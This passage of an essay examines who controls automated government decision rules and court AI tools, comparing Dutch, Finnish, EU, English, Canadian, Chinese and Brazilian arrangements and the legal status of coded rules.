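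Finland's parliamentary ombudsman had more success with automated tax decisions. After complaints, the deputy ombudsman concluded in 2019 that the tax administration's automated decision-making had no adequate basis in law. Parliament then passed general rules, in force since May 2023. An authority may now let a computer decide a case only if nothing in it calls for individual judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The authority must also base the processing rules on the law and document them. These requirements would have ruled out the 28-day limit, because deciding whether a long stay is temporary calls for individual judgement.

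The deputy ombudsman achieved this without the power to change the code. The criticism questioned whether the tax administration had the authority to automate at all, so correcting a few assessments could not resolve it. This kind of investigation is a better model for overseeing the rules a system imposes than one that checks whether its letters are polite and its website works.

Data protection authorities can give binding orders. In December 2021 the Dutch authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million over the childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of parents wrongly had to repay large amounts. The administration had used applicants' nationality in a model that selected applications for checks. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory by examining the data and the selection process, without each parent having to appeal. However, the fine only moved money from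 one part of the state to another and did not give the parents their benefits back.

The data protection authority's mandate is also narrower than its investigative powers. The municipality might store two correct dates securely, collect no unnecessary data and tell claimants that a computer decides, and still misinterpret the word "temporary". The authority could question whether the processing had a lawful basis, but a court that deals with benefits law every week is better suited to interpret that law.

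Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can in principle inspect a high-risk system's documentation and the data used to train and test it, and obtain the source code if those do not show whether the system complies. People can also complain to these authorities. But most duties for high-risk systems used by public authorities will apply only from December 2027, so there is no record yet of how well this supervision corrects the decisions of benefits agencies or immigration services.

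Even then, these authorities will mainly check the Act's own requirements, such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. They will still be unable to check hand-written decision rules. A municipality that replaced its old program with a model trained on the same decisions would come under closer supervision while still applying the same limit.

A supervisor could most easily find that limit by examining people who lost their benefit, instead of a sample of all claimants. The original program stopped 320 payments in its first year, and 200 of those should have continued. A random sample of 60 stopped payments would therefore contain about 37 mistakes. The supervisor would have to telephone the claimants to identify the mistakes, because the municipality's files contain only dates.

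## Who controls the systems that judges use?

Courts are harder to supervise than municipalities because judges must be free to decide cases without instructions from a government, a regulator or other judges. But somebody still chooses, configures and pays for the software that judges use, and those choices can influence judgments.

### Influence without an instruction

Suppose that the claimant with the sick mother appeals. The judge searches for earlier judgments about "temporary" stays with a tool from the justice ministry and finds forty. In the thirty oldest, the judges considered why the claimant had gone abroad. The ten newest discuss only the length of the stay, because by then the municipality had stopped asking for the reason on its form. The ministry has set the tool to show the newest judgments first, ten to a page. That is a sensible default, but a judge who reads only the first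 page will conclude that the reason does not matter. Nobody has instructed the judge, so the claimant has no interference to complain about.

In March 2020, the French government authorised the justice ministry to develop DataJust, an algorithm that would extract the amounts awarded for personal injuries from appeal judgments. One purpose was to produce an indicative scale of compensation to inform judges and the parties. Judges would have remained free to depart from the scale, but the ministry would have decided which injuries counted as similar and which judgments to include. France's highest administrative court upheld the decree in December 2021, but the ministry abandoned the project a few weeks later because it was too complex.

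Suppliers can have a similar influence. Microsoft's Copilot Chat became available on judges' devices in England and Wales in 2025, and Microsoft can change the underlying model without asking a judge. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarises a report by Natalie Byrom for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, which argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default. Here "by default" means that control can pass to a supplier without anyone deciding that it should.

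### The court's independence and the judge's

Giving judges control over the software protects the judiciary from ministers, but it may not protect individual judges from senior colleagues. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009) that judges must also be free from directives and pressure from within the judiciary, including from the president of their own court.

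In another Croatian case, a procedure meant to keep judgments consistent violated this freedom. At the country's High Commercial Court, a panel's judgment could not go to the parties until a "registration judge" outside the panel had approved it. If the two disagreed, a meeting of the court's judges could adopt a legal position that bound the panel. In *Hann-Invest* (July 2024), the EU Court of Justice accepted that courts may try to keep their case law consistent, but held that this procedure breached EU law because judges who had not heard the parties could change the outcome.

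The ruling was about people, but it probably also prohibits software from holding back an unusual judgment until a senior judge approves it. A warning that only the deciding judge sees is much easier to defend. A warning that also goes to the court's president is a difficult case, because the judge can ignore it but may hesitate to do so if the president has a say in promotions.

### Sentencing databases

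Judges have helped design systems meant to make their decisions more consistent. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Strathclyde began work on a Sentencing Information System for Scotland's High Court, which tries the most serious crimes. Scottish judges had wide discretion, with no mandatory sentence except for murder. Senior judges had long resisted any general policy on sentencing because they regarded every case as unique, but a database could give judges information without imposing a policy.

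A judge described the case by its main features, such as the offence and the offender's record. The system then showed the range of sentences that the court had passed in earlier cases with those features. It did not recommend a sentence.

The designers had to decide what made two cases similar. According to a case study in the REF, the national assessment of British university research, most sentencing data deal poorly with previous convictions and with offenders who have committed several offences at once. If a man commits a robbery and two assaults, a database that records only the robbery will make his sentence look harsh. The next judge to sentence someone for a single robbery may then choose a longer sentence than the earlier cases justify.

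In Scotland, judges worked with researchers, government officials and court officers to assemble a decision support system for sentencing, as Hutton (2013) describes in *From intuition to database*. Hutton uses this history to argue that some theories exaggerate how far information technology dehumanises decisions. The history is good evidence that judges can shape a system, but finding out whether the system affected their sentences would require comparing sentences before and after its introduction.

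The Scottish system later fell into disuse. The researchers had handed it to the court service, and a sentencing database quickly loses its value if new cases arrive late or incomplete. No rule required judges to consult it. Only judges had access, so a defence lawyer could not use it to point out that a proposed sentence lay outside the usual range. Ireland launched a similar system in 2010, partly based on the Scottish one. According to the University of Strathclyde's *Influence on judicial decision making*, Cyrus Tata, one of the Scottish researchers, advised the Irish judges and court service to make their system public, and judges, practitioners and members of the public all used it.

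Low use was a common problem. In 1996, the United States Sentencing Commission stopped maintaining ASSYST, a program for applying the federal sentencing guidelines, because probation officers seldom used it. In the 1980s, the criminologist Anthony Doob developed sentencing databases for several Canadian provinces, but few judges took an interest. Judges have little reason to look up their colleagues' sentences if the appeal court will not ask about them.

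New South Wales has kept its system running since about 1990. The Judicial Commission, an independent body whose members include the heads of the state's courts, maintains the sentencing statistics, and lawyers can subscribe to them. Australia's High Court addressed how judges should use such figures in *Hili v The Queen* (2010), holding that consistency means applying the same legal principles, not reaching numerically equal sentences. Past sentences show what courts have done but do not prove that the courts were right. This is one of the few clear legal limits on how far a system may standardise judgments, and it came from a court hearing an appeal, not from the body that runs the database.

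Scotland still lacks the kind of information its database was meant to provide. A commission whose findings were published by the Scottish Government found that decision-makers lack the information they need and that no single body has the authority to set data standards. Scotland's sentencing council has continued to study inconsistency, most recently in *Exploring Unwarranted Disparities in Sentencing in Scotland* (Tata, Gormley and colleagues, 2026).

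### England and Wales: judges write the conditions

Most courts now issuing guidelines on AI are thinking about language models. In October 2026, senior judges in England and Wales published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It guides their work on adopting AI with the Ministry of Justice and the courts service, HMCTS.

Under the statement, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI examines new tools and uses before they can go ahead. It considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection questions, and hears concerns about tools. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges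 may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. The responsible judge must check and approve every output.

The executive has its own plans for AI in the courts. The *AI action plan for justice* (2025) set up a Justice AI Unit in the Ministry of Justice, led by a chief AI officer, to coordinate AI across the justice system. In April 2026, HMCTS (2026) listed case summaries and AI search among the uses it was exploring. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reported in June that the deputy prime minister had announced AI tools for judges to tackle record backlogs. The ministry's pilot covers analysing case material, legal research and identifying cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News.

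These plans don't fit easily with the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which warns judges against using AI to research anything they cannot verify independently. Identifying cases that are ready for trial also affects the order in which they are heard, and judges are responsible for that order in England and Wales.

Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025) records a minister telling parliament in November 2025 that judges are constitutionally independent and set their own policies on AI. Judges do set the rules for using a tool, but the ministry funds the courts service and wants shorter queues, so it strongly influences which tools the steering group can consider. Managers at the Dutch fine collection agency had a similar problem, since they could choose only among the options the developers proposed.

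The requirement to check every output helps catch false statements, but it does much less to prevent standardisation. Suppose ten judges each use the same tool to summarise a benefits appeal, and every summary leaves out the claimant's letter about a sick relative. Each judge checks the summary against the file and finds every sentence correct. A judge who reads the whole file may still notice the letter, but only somebody who compares the summaries can discover that the tool regularly leaves out family circumstances.

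The steering group could make that comparison in a further pilot by giving the same files to judges with and without a summary, then measuring whether the summaries made their decisions more alike. The pilots that shaped the statement tested the tools' reliability, how much human checking they need and the handling of sensitive material. Independent evidence of any kind is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* summarises research which found that the justice system is deploying AI faster than anyone can independently evaluate its effects on the public.

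Colin Birss, the judge who issued the position statement, explained in April 2026 that language models do not answer the same question in the same way every time (quoted in Tumbridge and Peake, *When is AI use acceptable for legal matters*). This variation may limit uniformity and makes an answer harder to predict, but a model can still favour the same kinds of facts in most of its answers, as in the ten summaries.

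### Canada and Victoria

The Canadian Judicial Council, made up of the country's senior federally appointed judges, issued its first AI guidelines in 2024 mainly to raise awareness of the risks. Its second edition, from October 2026, encourages judges to use AI within limits. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that an appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Courts should be ready to explain how they have evaluated, approved and secured their systems, what the systems do and who oversees them.

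Individual judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, any more than they have to disclose help from a law clerk or a spelling checker. The comparison with a clerk holds for errors, because the judge is responsible for the judgment either way. It is less convincing for standardisation, because a clerk helps one judge, while a whole court may use the same model. A party who does not know that the judge used a model cannot object to this standardisation, so the court itself has to explain how its tools select and rank material.

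In September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts adopted much stricter guidelines. According to Carolino (2026), in *Quebec courts announce common guidelines for judges’ use of generative AI*, one reason is that none of these courts has a secure, authorised tool of its own. The guidelines treat judging as an exclusively human act and bar judges from using AI to reason about the law, analyse facts, weigh evidence or draft any part of their reasons.

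Judges may let AI produce a strictly descriptive summary of who said what and in which order. They may not enter their notes on a pending case. They may enter documents from the parties only if somebody has suitably verified the content, because a document could contain hidden instructions that skew the result. Confidential material is also a problem, and according to the guidelines, nearly everything judges work with is confidential.

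Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) reports criticism of the guidelines by Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer. Shniger agrees that AI should not judge, but argues that a list of prohibitions leaves judges unsure what they may do, and that the guidelines advise them to abstain when in doubt. In his view, barring AI from identifying what matters in a summary wastes its main strength, pointing out inconsistencies.

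This criticism is fair as a comment on usability, but courts without an approved tool can reasonably start with prohibitions. The idea of a strictly descriptive summary is also weak, because a two-page summary of a 300-page file has to leave out most of the file, which involves a judgement about relevance even if the summary draws no conclusions. Of these guidelines, Quebec's come closest to accounting for how a tool can influence a judge through what it selects, but they rely on a type of summary that hardly exists. While judges use AI so little, the guidelines prevent standardisation only as a side effect.

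In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, issued guidelines that bar judges from using generative AI to decide cases. Judges may use court-approved tools to find case materials, prepare summaries and chronologies, support legal research and proofread (Carolino, 2026, *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*). Under the guidelines, using these tools does not replace reading or listening to the evidence. This protects a judge against a poor summary of the file, but there is no comparable safeguard for legal research, because nobody can read all the judgments that a search has missed.

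### China: search duties and warnings

China's courts use software to make judgments more alike. Since 2020, the Supreme People's Court has required judges to search for similar cases in situations such as when the law offers no clear rule or when a court president or division head asks for a search. In 2024 the court opened a national database of selected cases and told judges to search it whenever they try a case. If a party relies on a case from the database, the judge must respond in the judgment.

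The duty to respond gives parties a way to argue about similarity, which most other systems lack. But the Supreme People's Court decides which cases enter the database. By leaving out a line of judgments, it can remove an interpretation from judges' searches without overruling it.

Some Chinese courts use software that compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and warns the judge if it deviates too much. In some versions, the warning also reaches the judge's superiors. In a December 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court supported such warnings as a tool for managing the courts. It also stated that AI may never replace a judge, that its results are only for reference, and that users may decline its help at any time. But a judge can decline a suggestion much more easily than a warning that a division head has already read.

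China's constitution gives the power to judge independently to the courts rather than to individual judges, and the Communist Party leads the courts. Supervision by a court's leadership therefore conflicts less with Chinese law than it would with the European rulings on internal independence.

Deviation warnings can narrow the range of sentences more than anyone intended. Suppose the sentences judges would choose for a type of robbery are normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months. In the first year, the software warns about any draft sentence more than nine months (1.5 standard deviations) from the average. Each judge who receives a warning moves the sentence to the edge of the permitted band. Every year the software recalculates the band from the previous year's sentences.

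If *c* is the distance from the average to the edge of the band, divided by six months, the variance of the sentences that judges actually pass, as a share of the original variance, is

2Φ(*c*) − 1 − 2*c*φ(*c*) + 2*c*²(1 − Φ(*c*))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function.

| Year | Permitted distance from the average | Drafts that trigger a warning | Standard deviation of sentences passed |
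|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.0 months | 13% | 5.3 months |
| Second | 7.9 months | 19% | 5.0 months |
| Third | 7.5 months | 21% | 4.9 months |
| In the long run | 7.1 months | 23% | 4.8 months |

The share of drafts that trigger a warning rises from 13% to 23%, although the crimes, the law and the judges' own views have not changed. Real judges may ignore some warnings, and a court could keep the original band instead of recalculating it. But if judges came to agree with the software, the range would shrink further. Whoever decides how to calculate the band therefore has a large influence on sentencing.

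A 2019 French act makes it a crime to reuse judges' identities from published judgments to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they work. This protects judges from pressure but makes it harder for outside researchers to find out whether a decision support system is making individual judges work more alike.

### Brazil: a national council

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of most of the country's courts, adopted binding rules on AI in March 2025. Judges hold nine of the council's fifteen seats, and prosecutors, lawyers and citizens hold the others. Courts can develop or buy their own systems, but they must register them on a national platform and classify them by risk. A national committee can revise the risk categories.

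The resolution bans some uses, such as predicting from someone's personal traits whether they will commit a crime. Systems that assess evidence or apply the law to the facts of a case are high-risk, so courts must assess their impact and monitor them. If a court cannot remove a discriminatory bias, it must stop using the system. Judges must be able to change whatever a system proposes. They can choose whether to mention in a judgment that generative AI helped draft it, but the court's internal system must automatically record that AI was used.

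A court could use these records to measure standardisation by comparing drafts written with and without AI, and by checking whether judges who use the same model give increasingly similar reasons.

However, the resolution treats uniformity mainly as a benefit. It classifies detecting patterns in decisions, and deviations from them, as a low-risk use if it supports human evaluation without replacing it, and lists more uniform case law as a purpose of that use. Uniformity makes sense for precedents that Brazilian law requires judges to follow, but less sense for open terms whose meaning the courts have not yet settled.

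### Who can do what

The arrangements differ most in who has the power to configure a system and to stop its use.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tools | Who configures them | Who monitors them | Who can stop their use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | The ministry and courts service propose tools, and a steering group led by a judge clears them | The ministry, courts service and suppliers, under the judges' conditions | The steering group | The steering group can block new uses |
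| Victoria | The court | The court and its suppliers | The court | The court |
| China | The supreme court and local courts | The same courts and their suppliers | Court leaders | Court leaders |
| Brazil | Each court, within national rules | Each court and its suppliers | Each court and the national council | Each court, and the council through its rules |
| Scotland's sentencing database | Judges and researchers | Researchers, with judges and officials | The court service | The court service |

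Ordinary judges have little formal power in any of the current systems except to decline a tool or disregard its output, and the parties have even less. In Scotland, however, some judges helped decide how the database would describe their cases, which gave them influence over the categories as well as over whether to use the results.

### Courts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if a court is meant to use it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Systems for purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, are outside this category. A tool that drafts the legal reasoning in a judgment would clearly be high-risk. A tool that finds and ranks precedents would normally be high-risk too, although its supplier might argue that searching is only a preparatory task, which the Act can exempt.

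Another exemption could cover the warning systems. Under Article 6, a system may fall outside the high-risk category if it only detects deviations from earlier decision patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. One example in the recitals is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. A supplier could describe deviation warnings for judges in the same way. That argument is weak if the warning appears before the judgment is final, because the assessment is not yet complete. The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people.

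The Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later ones. This is relevant to standardisation because it could apply to a sentencing band that a system recalculates from the sentences it has already influenced. It would apply only if somebody could show that the result is biased, and a narrower range of sentences is not necessarily biased.

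Member states must assign supervision of these systems to their data protection authority or to another authority that meets the same conditions of independence. The authority may not interfere with courts "when acting in their judicial capacity". Similarly, under the GDPR, data protection authorities cannot supervise how courts process personal data in their judicial work.

An authority could therefore examine a supplier's test results, or order the supplier to correct a search tool that misses judgments in a minority language, but it could not tell a judge which judgments to follow. The setting that puts the newest judgments first falls between these cases, because it is part of a product but also influences which interpretation of "temporary" judges will find. If a court has built the tool itself, an order to change the ranking would go directly to that court, and the Act does not settle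 whether choosing the ranking is part of the court's judicial work.

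## Who should exercise control?

Suppose a municipal councillor wants to know who decided that a "temporary" stay abroad ends after 28 days. The alderman refers her to the ministry, because the act is national. The ministry answers that municipalities carry out the act. The municipality's IT department sends her the specification, which gives the number but not who chose it. All three have answered truthfully, but she still has nobody to hold responsible for the rule.

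Lokin describes the same gap in Dutch government as a whole. She writes that it is unclear who answers for the interpretation of the law that goes into a system. It could be the legislature, which explains its intentions while a bill is before parliament, the responsible minister, or the agency that carries out the act. The question becomes harder when a municipality or an independent agency carries out the government's policy. Lokin also asks what these interpretations mean for the position of the courts. She leaves the answers to further research. Internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a Dutch government discussion paper, acknowledges the more basic problem that it may be unclear which rules or facts a decision rests on.

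Five questions help to compare those who might exercise control. Are they in any way accountable to voters? Do they understand both the law and the software? Can they act before a rule harms anyone? Are they independent of whoever built the system? Can they change the rule, or only criticise it?

### Parliament and ministers

The case for the legislature rests on its authority. If parliament decides that carers may stay abroad for three months, every municipality has to follow, and voters know whom to blame. Oskamp and Tragter wanted the legislator to take part in building the systems, and Lokin wants it to take back control of digital execution. In September 2020, a committee of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch upper house, set up a working group to find out how the house could help to steer the government's use of algorithms, as the house's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*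 (2023) records.

Parliament has little time for such detail, however. Lokin observes that the lower house is losing interest in lawmaking and deals with most bills in committee meetings that are not always well attended. Members who hardly debate the text of a bill will probably not study the code either. Making them settle every decision rule in advance would also defeat the purpose of an open term.

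Parliament can still control whether a computer decides without working out how it does so. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018), in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat*, point to Germany, where an authority may fully automate an administrative decision only if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Setting such conditions is much less work for members than reading specifications. But German lawyers do not think that every open term leaves a margin of assessment, so the word "temporary" might not prevent automation. The restriction also does not apply if an official confirms the result, even if that official sees only two dates.

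Some New Zealand acts already let agencies use automated systems to make decisions. *Legislation as Code*, a study by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, recommends that parliament give more guidance on how to assess whether such a system is reasonably reliable. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which funded the study, says in its summary, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021), that this assessment should include whether the system interprets the law reliably. Parliament would then set the standard and leave the individual decision rules to others.

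A minister can act faster than parliament and has to answer to it. A single ministerial interpretation of "temporary" would also stop one municipality from using a limit of 28 days while its neighbour uses 60. But ministers want short queues and low costs as well as correct decisions, and the Australian government went ahead with the Robodebt scheme despite legal advice that income averaging was inconsistent with the legislation.

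Dutch ministers have shown limited enthusiasm for this role. Van Eck and colleagues report that the minister for legal protection told parliament in 2018 that publishing decision rules would burden agencies and add little transparency. Responsibility for the quality of legislation has since moved to a state secretary. Lokin points out that the subject therefore no longer has a direct representative in the council of ministers.

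Defenders of ministerial control can rightly reply that parliament can question a minister and force one to resign, which it can't do with a programmer. But members of parliament can only ask about choices they know of, and they would not have known about the policy lawyer's email on stays of four weeks. Ministerial responsibility for a system's content therefore requires the publication that the minister considered of little use.

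### Agencies and their suppliers

The agency usually has the legal power to decide and a budget for the software, so it can order a change. It also sees how a decision rule works in thousands of files. Van Eck and colleagues want the agency to have control instead of the software developers.

They also describe an unwritten Danish principle called "administrative law by design". It requires an authority that introduces a system to make sure that the system's development, programming and use respect the relevant legislation and the principles of good administration. The authority must show this by following a set procedure and documenting the result. Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, argue that the programming must comply with the principles of good administration whether the authority or an outside supplier does it.

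One objection to control by the agency is that it would be checking its own work. In *De A is van algoritme*, Al Khatib, Lokin and colleagues (2024) see a common thread in several Dutch scandals about algorithms. Agencies had considerable discretion in designing the algorithms that select people for checks, but disclosed little or nothing about how they used it. An agency with a backlog may also prefer an easily applied rule to one that fits the statute.

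Nobody else can take over the agency's daily choices. A parliament or court that wanted to settle each default value and data field would need its own benefits experts and programmers, and would soon become an agency itself. It is therefore more realistic to leave the agency in charge and give outsiders the information and power to correct it.

Developers often decide what the law means in practice, though hardly anyone argues that they should. Zouridis and colleagues found that developers determine which "loopholes" in legislation are acceptable and which need repair. Developers are well placed to notice gaps. For example, a programmer who has to enter a default value for a blank return date has found a question that the lawyers overlooked. But programmers are not elected, and a supplier with a deadline has little reason to stop work until the municipality answers the question.

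A contract could require developers to report gaps and name the person at the municipality who must decide. This would have helped with the blank return date. It would have done less about the 28-day limit, because the lawyer's email seemed to contain the answer and the analyst didn't see a gap.

### Outside experts and courts

An independent body could combine lawyers and programmers who have no stake in the system. In the Netherlands, the Council of State must advise on acts of parliament and on orders in council, the general rules the government makes under an act. Van Eck and colleagues suggest compulsory advice on decision rules too, from the Council of State or a less weighty body. They expect this duty to have a preventive effect, because the agency would have to disclose and justify its interpretations.

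A body that reviewed every decision rule could face an enormous workload. The annual Dutch tax plan alone may affect many rules, and hundreds of municipalities buy their own software. Examining everything thoroughly would delay improvements as well as mistakes. The body's members would also lack an electoral mandate, so they could hardly choose between a generous and a strict policy towards carers. An advisory role avoids that problem, and the body could limit its workload by reviewing only rules that interpret an open term for many people. But the agency may ignore the advice, and somebody still has to decide which rules to submit.

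Courts have the final say on what a statute means, and they are independent of the agency. But they usually act after the harm is done and on one case at a time. Al Khatib and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as an example. The effects of selecting parents by nationality stayed hidden for so long partly because judges reviewed each parent's repayment separately and could not see the system as a whole.

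Publishing the decision rule would reduce this drawback, since a judge who can read the rule can see from the first case that it affects every carer. But that case would come no sooner, because somebody would still have to lose the benefit, recognise the problem and appeal.

### Users and addressees

Users and addressees know facts about a case that others don't. A claimant knows that she is caring for her sick mother, and the official learns this by telephoning her. But neither is suited to writing a general rule, because the official sees only a small share of the files and a carer will understandably propose a rule that favours carers.

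People affected by a decision can help control the rules by making the agency reconsider them. Van Eck and colleagues suggest that when somebody objects to a decision, the agency should have to review how the software's rules worked out in that case. They also recall that in 2000 Zouridis called for a hardship clause in legislation that computers execute. Such a clause requires the authority to consider whether the normal result is reasonable for the individual, and allows it to depart from that result.

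A hardship clause mainly helps people who ask for an exception, and an agency can interpret "hardship" so narrowly that it almost never grants one. Van Eck and colleagues therefore insist that agencies take the clause seriously, and they suggest using it to improve the automated system. If three carers obtained an exception for the same reason, the municipality would have to look at the 28-day limit itself.

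| Candidate | Hold by voters | Knowledge | Timing | Independence from the builder | Power to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Direct | General law, little about software | Before use | High | Yes, but slowly |
| Minister | Through parliament | Legal staff, some technical staff | Before and during use | Low if the ministry ordered the system | Yes, within the act |
| Agency | Through a minister or council | Best knowledge of the files | Throughout | None | Yes |
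| Developers and suppliers | None | Software, little law | Throughout | None | In practice, but without authority |
| Expert body | None of its own | Law and software | Before use | High | Usually only advice |
| Courts | None, by design | Law | After a decision | High | They can reject the rule, but the agency must change the code |
| Users and addressees | Addressees can vote | Facts of the case | During use | Low for users, high for addressees | No |

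The agency does well on everything except independence, while the more independent candidates either act slowly or depend on someone else to change the code. No single candidate provides full control, so someone outside the agency needs some means of making it act. How strong those means are depends on the legal status of the rule the outsider wants to change.

### The legal status of a decision rule

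A line of code that stops a benefit after 28 days can have the same effect on a claimant as a regulation. To adopt a regulation, a municipality needs a legal power and must publish the text, but it can change the line of code without either.

Van Eck and colleagues want the decision rules in software to have a legal status. As Lokin explains, Marlies van Eck argued in her 2018 dissertation that a decision rule ensures that an agency carries out a choice about the law in the same way in every case, so writing decision rules amounts to formulating policy. Another Dutch scholar, Wolswinkel, similarly sees algorithms as general decision rules, comparable to an authority's settled practice.

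Van Eck and colleagues would accept no status lower than that of a policy rule for the rules in a program. In Dutch law, a policy rule is a published rule about how an authority interprets a provision, establishes facts or weighs interests. It binds the authority, except in special circumstances. If the 28-day limit were a policy rule, the municipal executive would have to adopt and publish it. The program would also need an input for special circumstances, such as a field for the reason for the stay. Van Eck and colleagues consider a higher status justified because automated decisions are becoming more important. With that status, the Council of State would have to advise on the rule.

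Lokin sees no reason or room for a separate legal status for the code. She argues that the law can be laid down only once. Parliament makes it, delegates the power to make it, or leaves the authority room to interpret it. The code is then a technical translation that prescribes nothing of its own. She also rejects writing code into the act itself, an option that a committee of the upper house had raised.

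In practice, Lokin and van Eck are closer than this suggests, since both want a policy rule to state how "temporary" is interpreted. They disagree about what happens when the published text and the code differ. Suppose the executive publishes a policy rule allowing carers three months, but the supplier leaves the 28-day limit in the program. In Lokin's view, the code is wrong. If the decision rule in the program were itself a policy rule, the municipality would have two conflicting policy rules, and a carer might first have to argue about which one counts.

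Van Eck's approach has an advantage when nobody has noticed that a decision rule interprets the act. If every decision rule needed the status of a policy rule, the municipality would have to publish the 28-day limit even though the analyst considered it obvious. Lokin's approach depends on somebody recognising that the act leaves a choice and asking for a policy rule before programming starts.

How serious this weakness is depends on whether any legal rules can be coded without interpretation. Lokin distinguishes objective criteria, which the code must faithfully reflect, from open terms and discretion, which need a policy before they can be coded. Al Khatib and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the Dutch Unemployment Insurance Act. A program can calculate how many working hours somebody has lost, but it can establish whether that person is "available" for work only once the agency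 has a policy. *Legislation as Code* argues that all rules in natural language need some interpretation. The speed limit experiment supports this, since the programmers had to decide what counted as one offence even though the limit was objective.

Dutch authorities have no general duty to make policy rules. Lokin wants such a duty for decisions that authorities make with digital means, and suggests adding it to a bill that would strengthen the safeguards in the General Administrative Law Act. Wolswinkel has pointed out that this would set a higher standard for digital decisions than for others, which is what Lokin intends. She also wants agencies to set out the choices behind the rules and models that select people for checks. But in its 2025 response to a consultation, the cabinet emphasised the transparency of the algorithms and paid less attention to the policy behind them.

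The wording of such a duty matters. Under the Dutch Environment and Planning Act, a municipality that regulates the appearance of buildings must adopt policy rules if its requirements need interpretation. Lokin asks whether the same condition would make sense for digital execution or would let agencies avoid the duty. The example of the invented municipality suggests that agencies could avoid it, because an official who believes that "temporary" plainly means 28 days will conclude in good faith that no policy rule is necessary.

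### Code below the text

*Legislation as Code* treats software as subordinate to the written law. In a passage that Lokin quotes, it says that computational models "are not the law or equivalent to the law". They are only interpretations and should be scrutinised as closely as any other interpretation that does not come from a court. People must always be able to argue that a model is wrong, and need a clear and reliable process for doing so.

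This view allows several models of the same act to coexist. A municipality, a legal aid centre and a university could each publish one, and a judge could reject all three. If a carer kept the benefit under the legal aid centre's model but not under the municipality's, the difference would show which interpretation the parties disagreed about.

Some governments have tried coding the rules themselves. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* describes projects in New Zealand, New South Wales, France and Canada in which drafters and coders work together to produce both a text and an official coded version. Companies could then use the government's version instead of interpreting the rules themselves, which could save a great deal of work. Burdon, who reports on coding an Australian act on the design and distribution of financial products for use in business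 systems, stresses how complex such work is. But if the official code contains a mistake, every company that uses it will repeat that mistake.

The word "official" does not specify what happens when the code and the text differ. Hildebrandt reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal effect, for example because a legislature has given code the force of law. The term excludes tools that help people draft or apply a text. The table shows why this distinction matters for the 28-day limit.

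| Status of the coded limit | Who may change it | How a carer can challenge it | What if the text of the act is more generous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has the force of law | The legislature | By invoking higher law, such as a treaty | A court must choose between two official versions, unless the act ranks them |
| It is a policy rule (van Eck) | The municipal executive, by publishing a new rule | By invoking the act or special circumstances | The act prevails |
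| It has no status, but a policy rule must precede it (Lokin) | The executive changes the policy rule and has the code adapted | By invoking the act, special circumstances or the published policy rule | The act prevails |
| It is only an interpretation (*Legislation as Code*) | Whoever wrote the model | By arguing that it misreads the act | The act prevails |

Stating a limit in a policy rule makes it easier to find, but does not give everyone a way to challenge it in court. Dutch administrative courts don't hear direct appeals against policy rules, so a carers' organisation that reads about the 28-day limit in the municipal gazette has to wait until the municipality applies it to somebody, or try the civil courts. It could still write to the executive or the council immediately, which would be impossible if the limit existed only in the program.

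### Making and applying the law at once

The dispute about status is partly about the separation of powers. Traditionally, parliament makes a general rule, an official applies it to a person and a court can check the result. With an automated system, whoever writes the decision rule also determines the outcome for everyone who meets its conditions, with no official in between who might read the act differently. By defining "temporary", the municipality's analyst unknowingly decided 300 people's cases.

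Giving code the force of law would not solve this problem, even if parliament voted on it. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation, *Legislation as Code* concludes that parliament should not pass laws in the form of code, because this would weaken the courts, upset the separation of powers and make the executive too strong. The likely reasons are that few members of parliament can read code, so they would depend on the government's specialists to tell them what it does, and that a court would have much less left to interpret once the code had defined "temporary" for every possible input.

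The study applies its argument to a New Zealand bill for a compulsory internet filter. The bill left government agencies too much power to decide how the filter would work, and nobody had yet written the procedures for review and appeal. An elected parliament would have approved the filter without knowing what it would block or how people could object.

One can reply that agencies drew up guidelines, applied them and decided on objections long before they had computers. Lokin herself prefers to speak of spreading power instead of separating it, with checks that keep the branches of government in balance. On that view, it isn't necessarily wrong for one agency to write and run a decision rule, provided somebody else can find out about the rule and overturn it.

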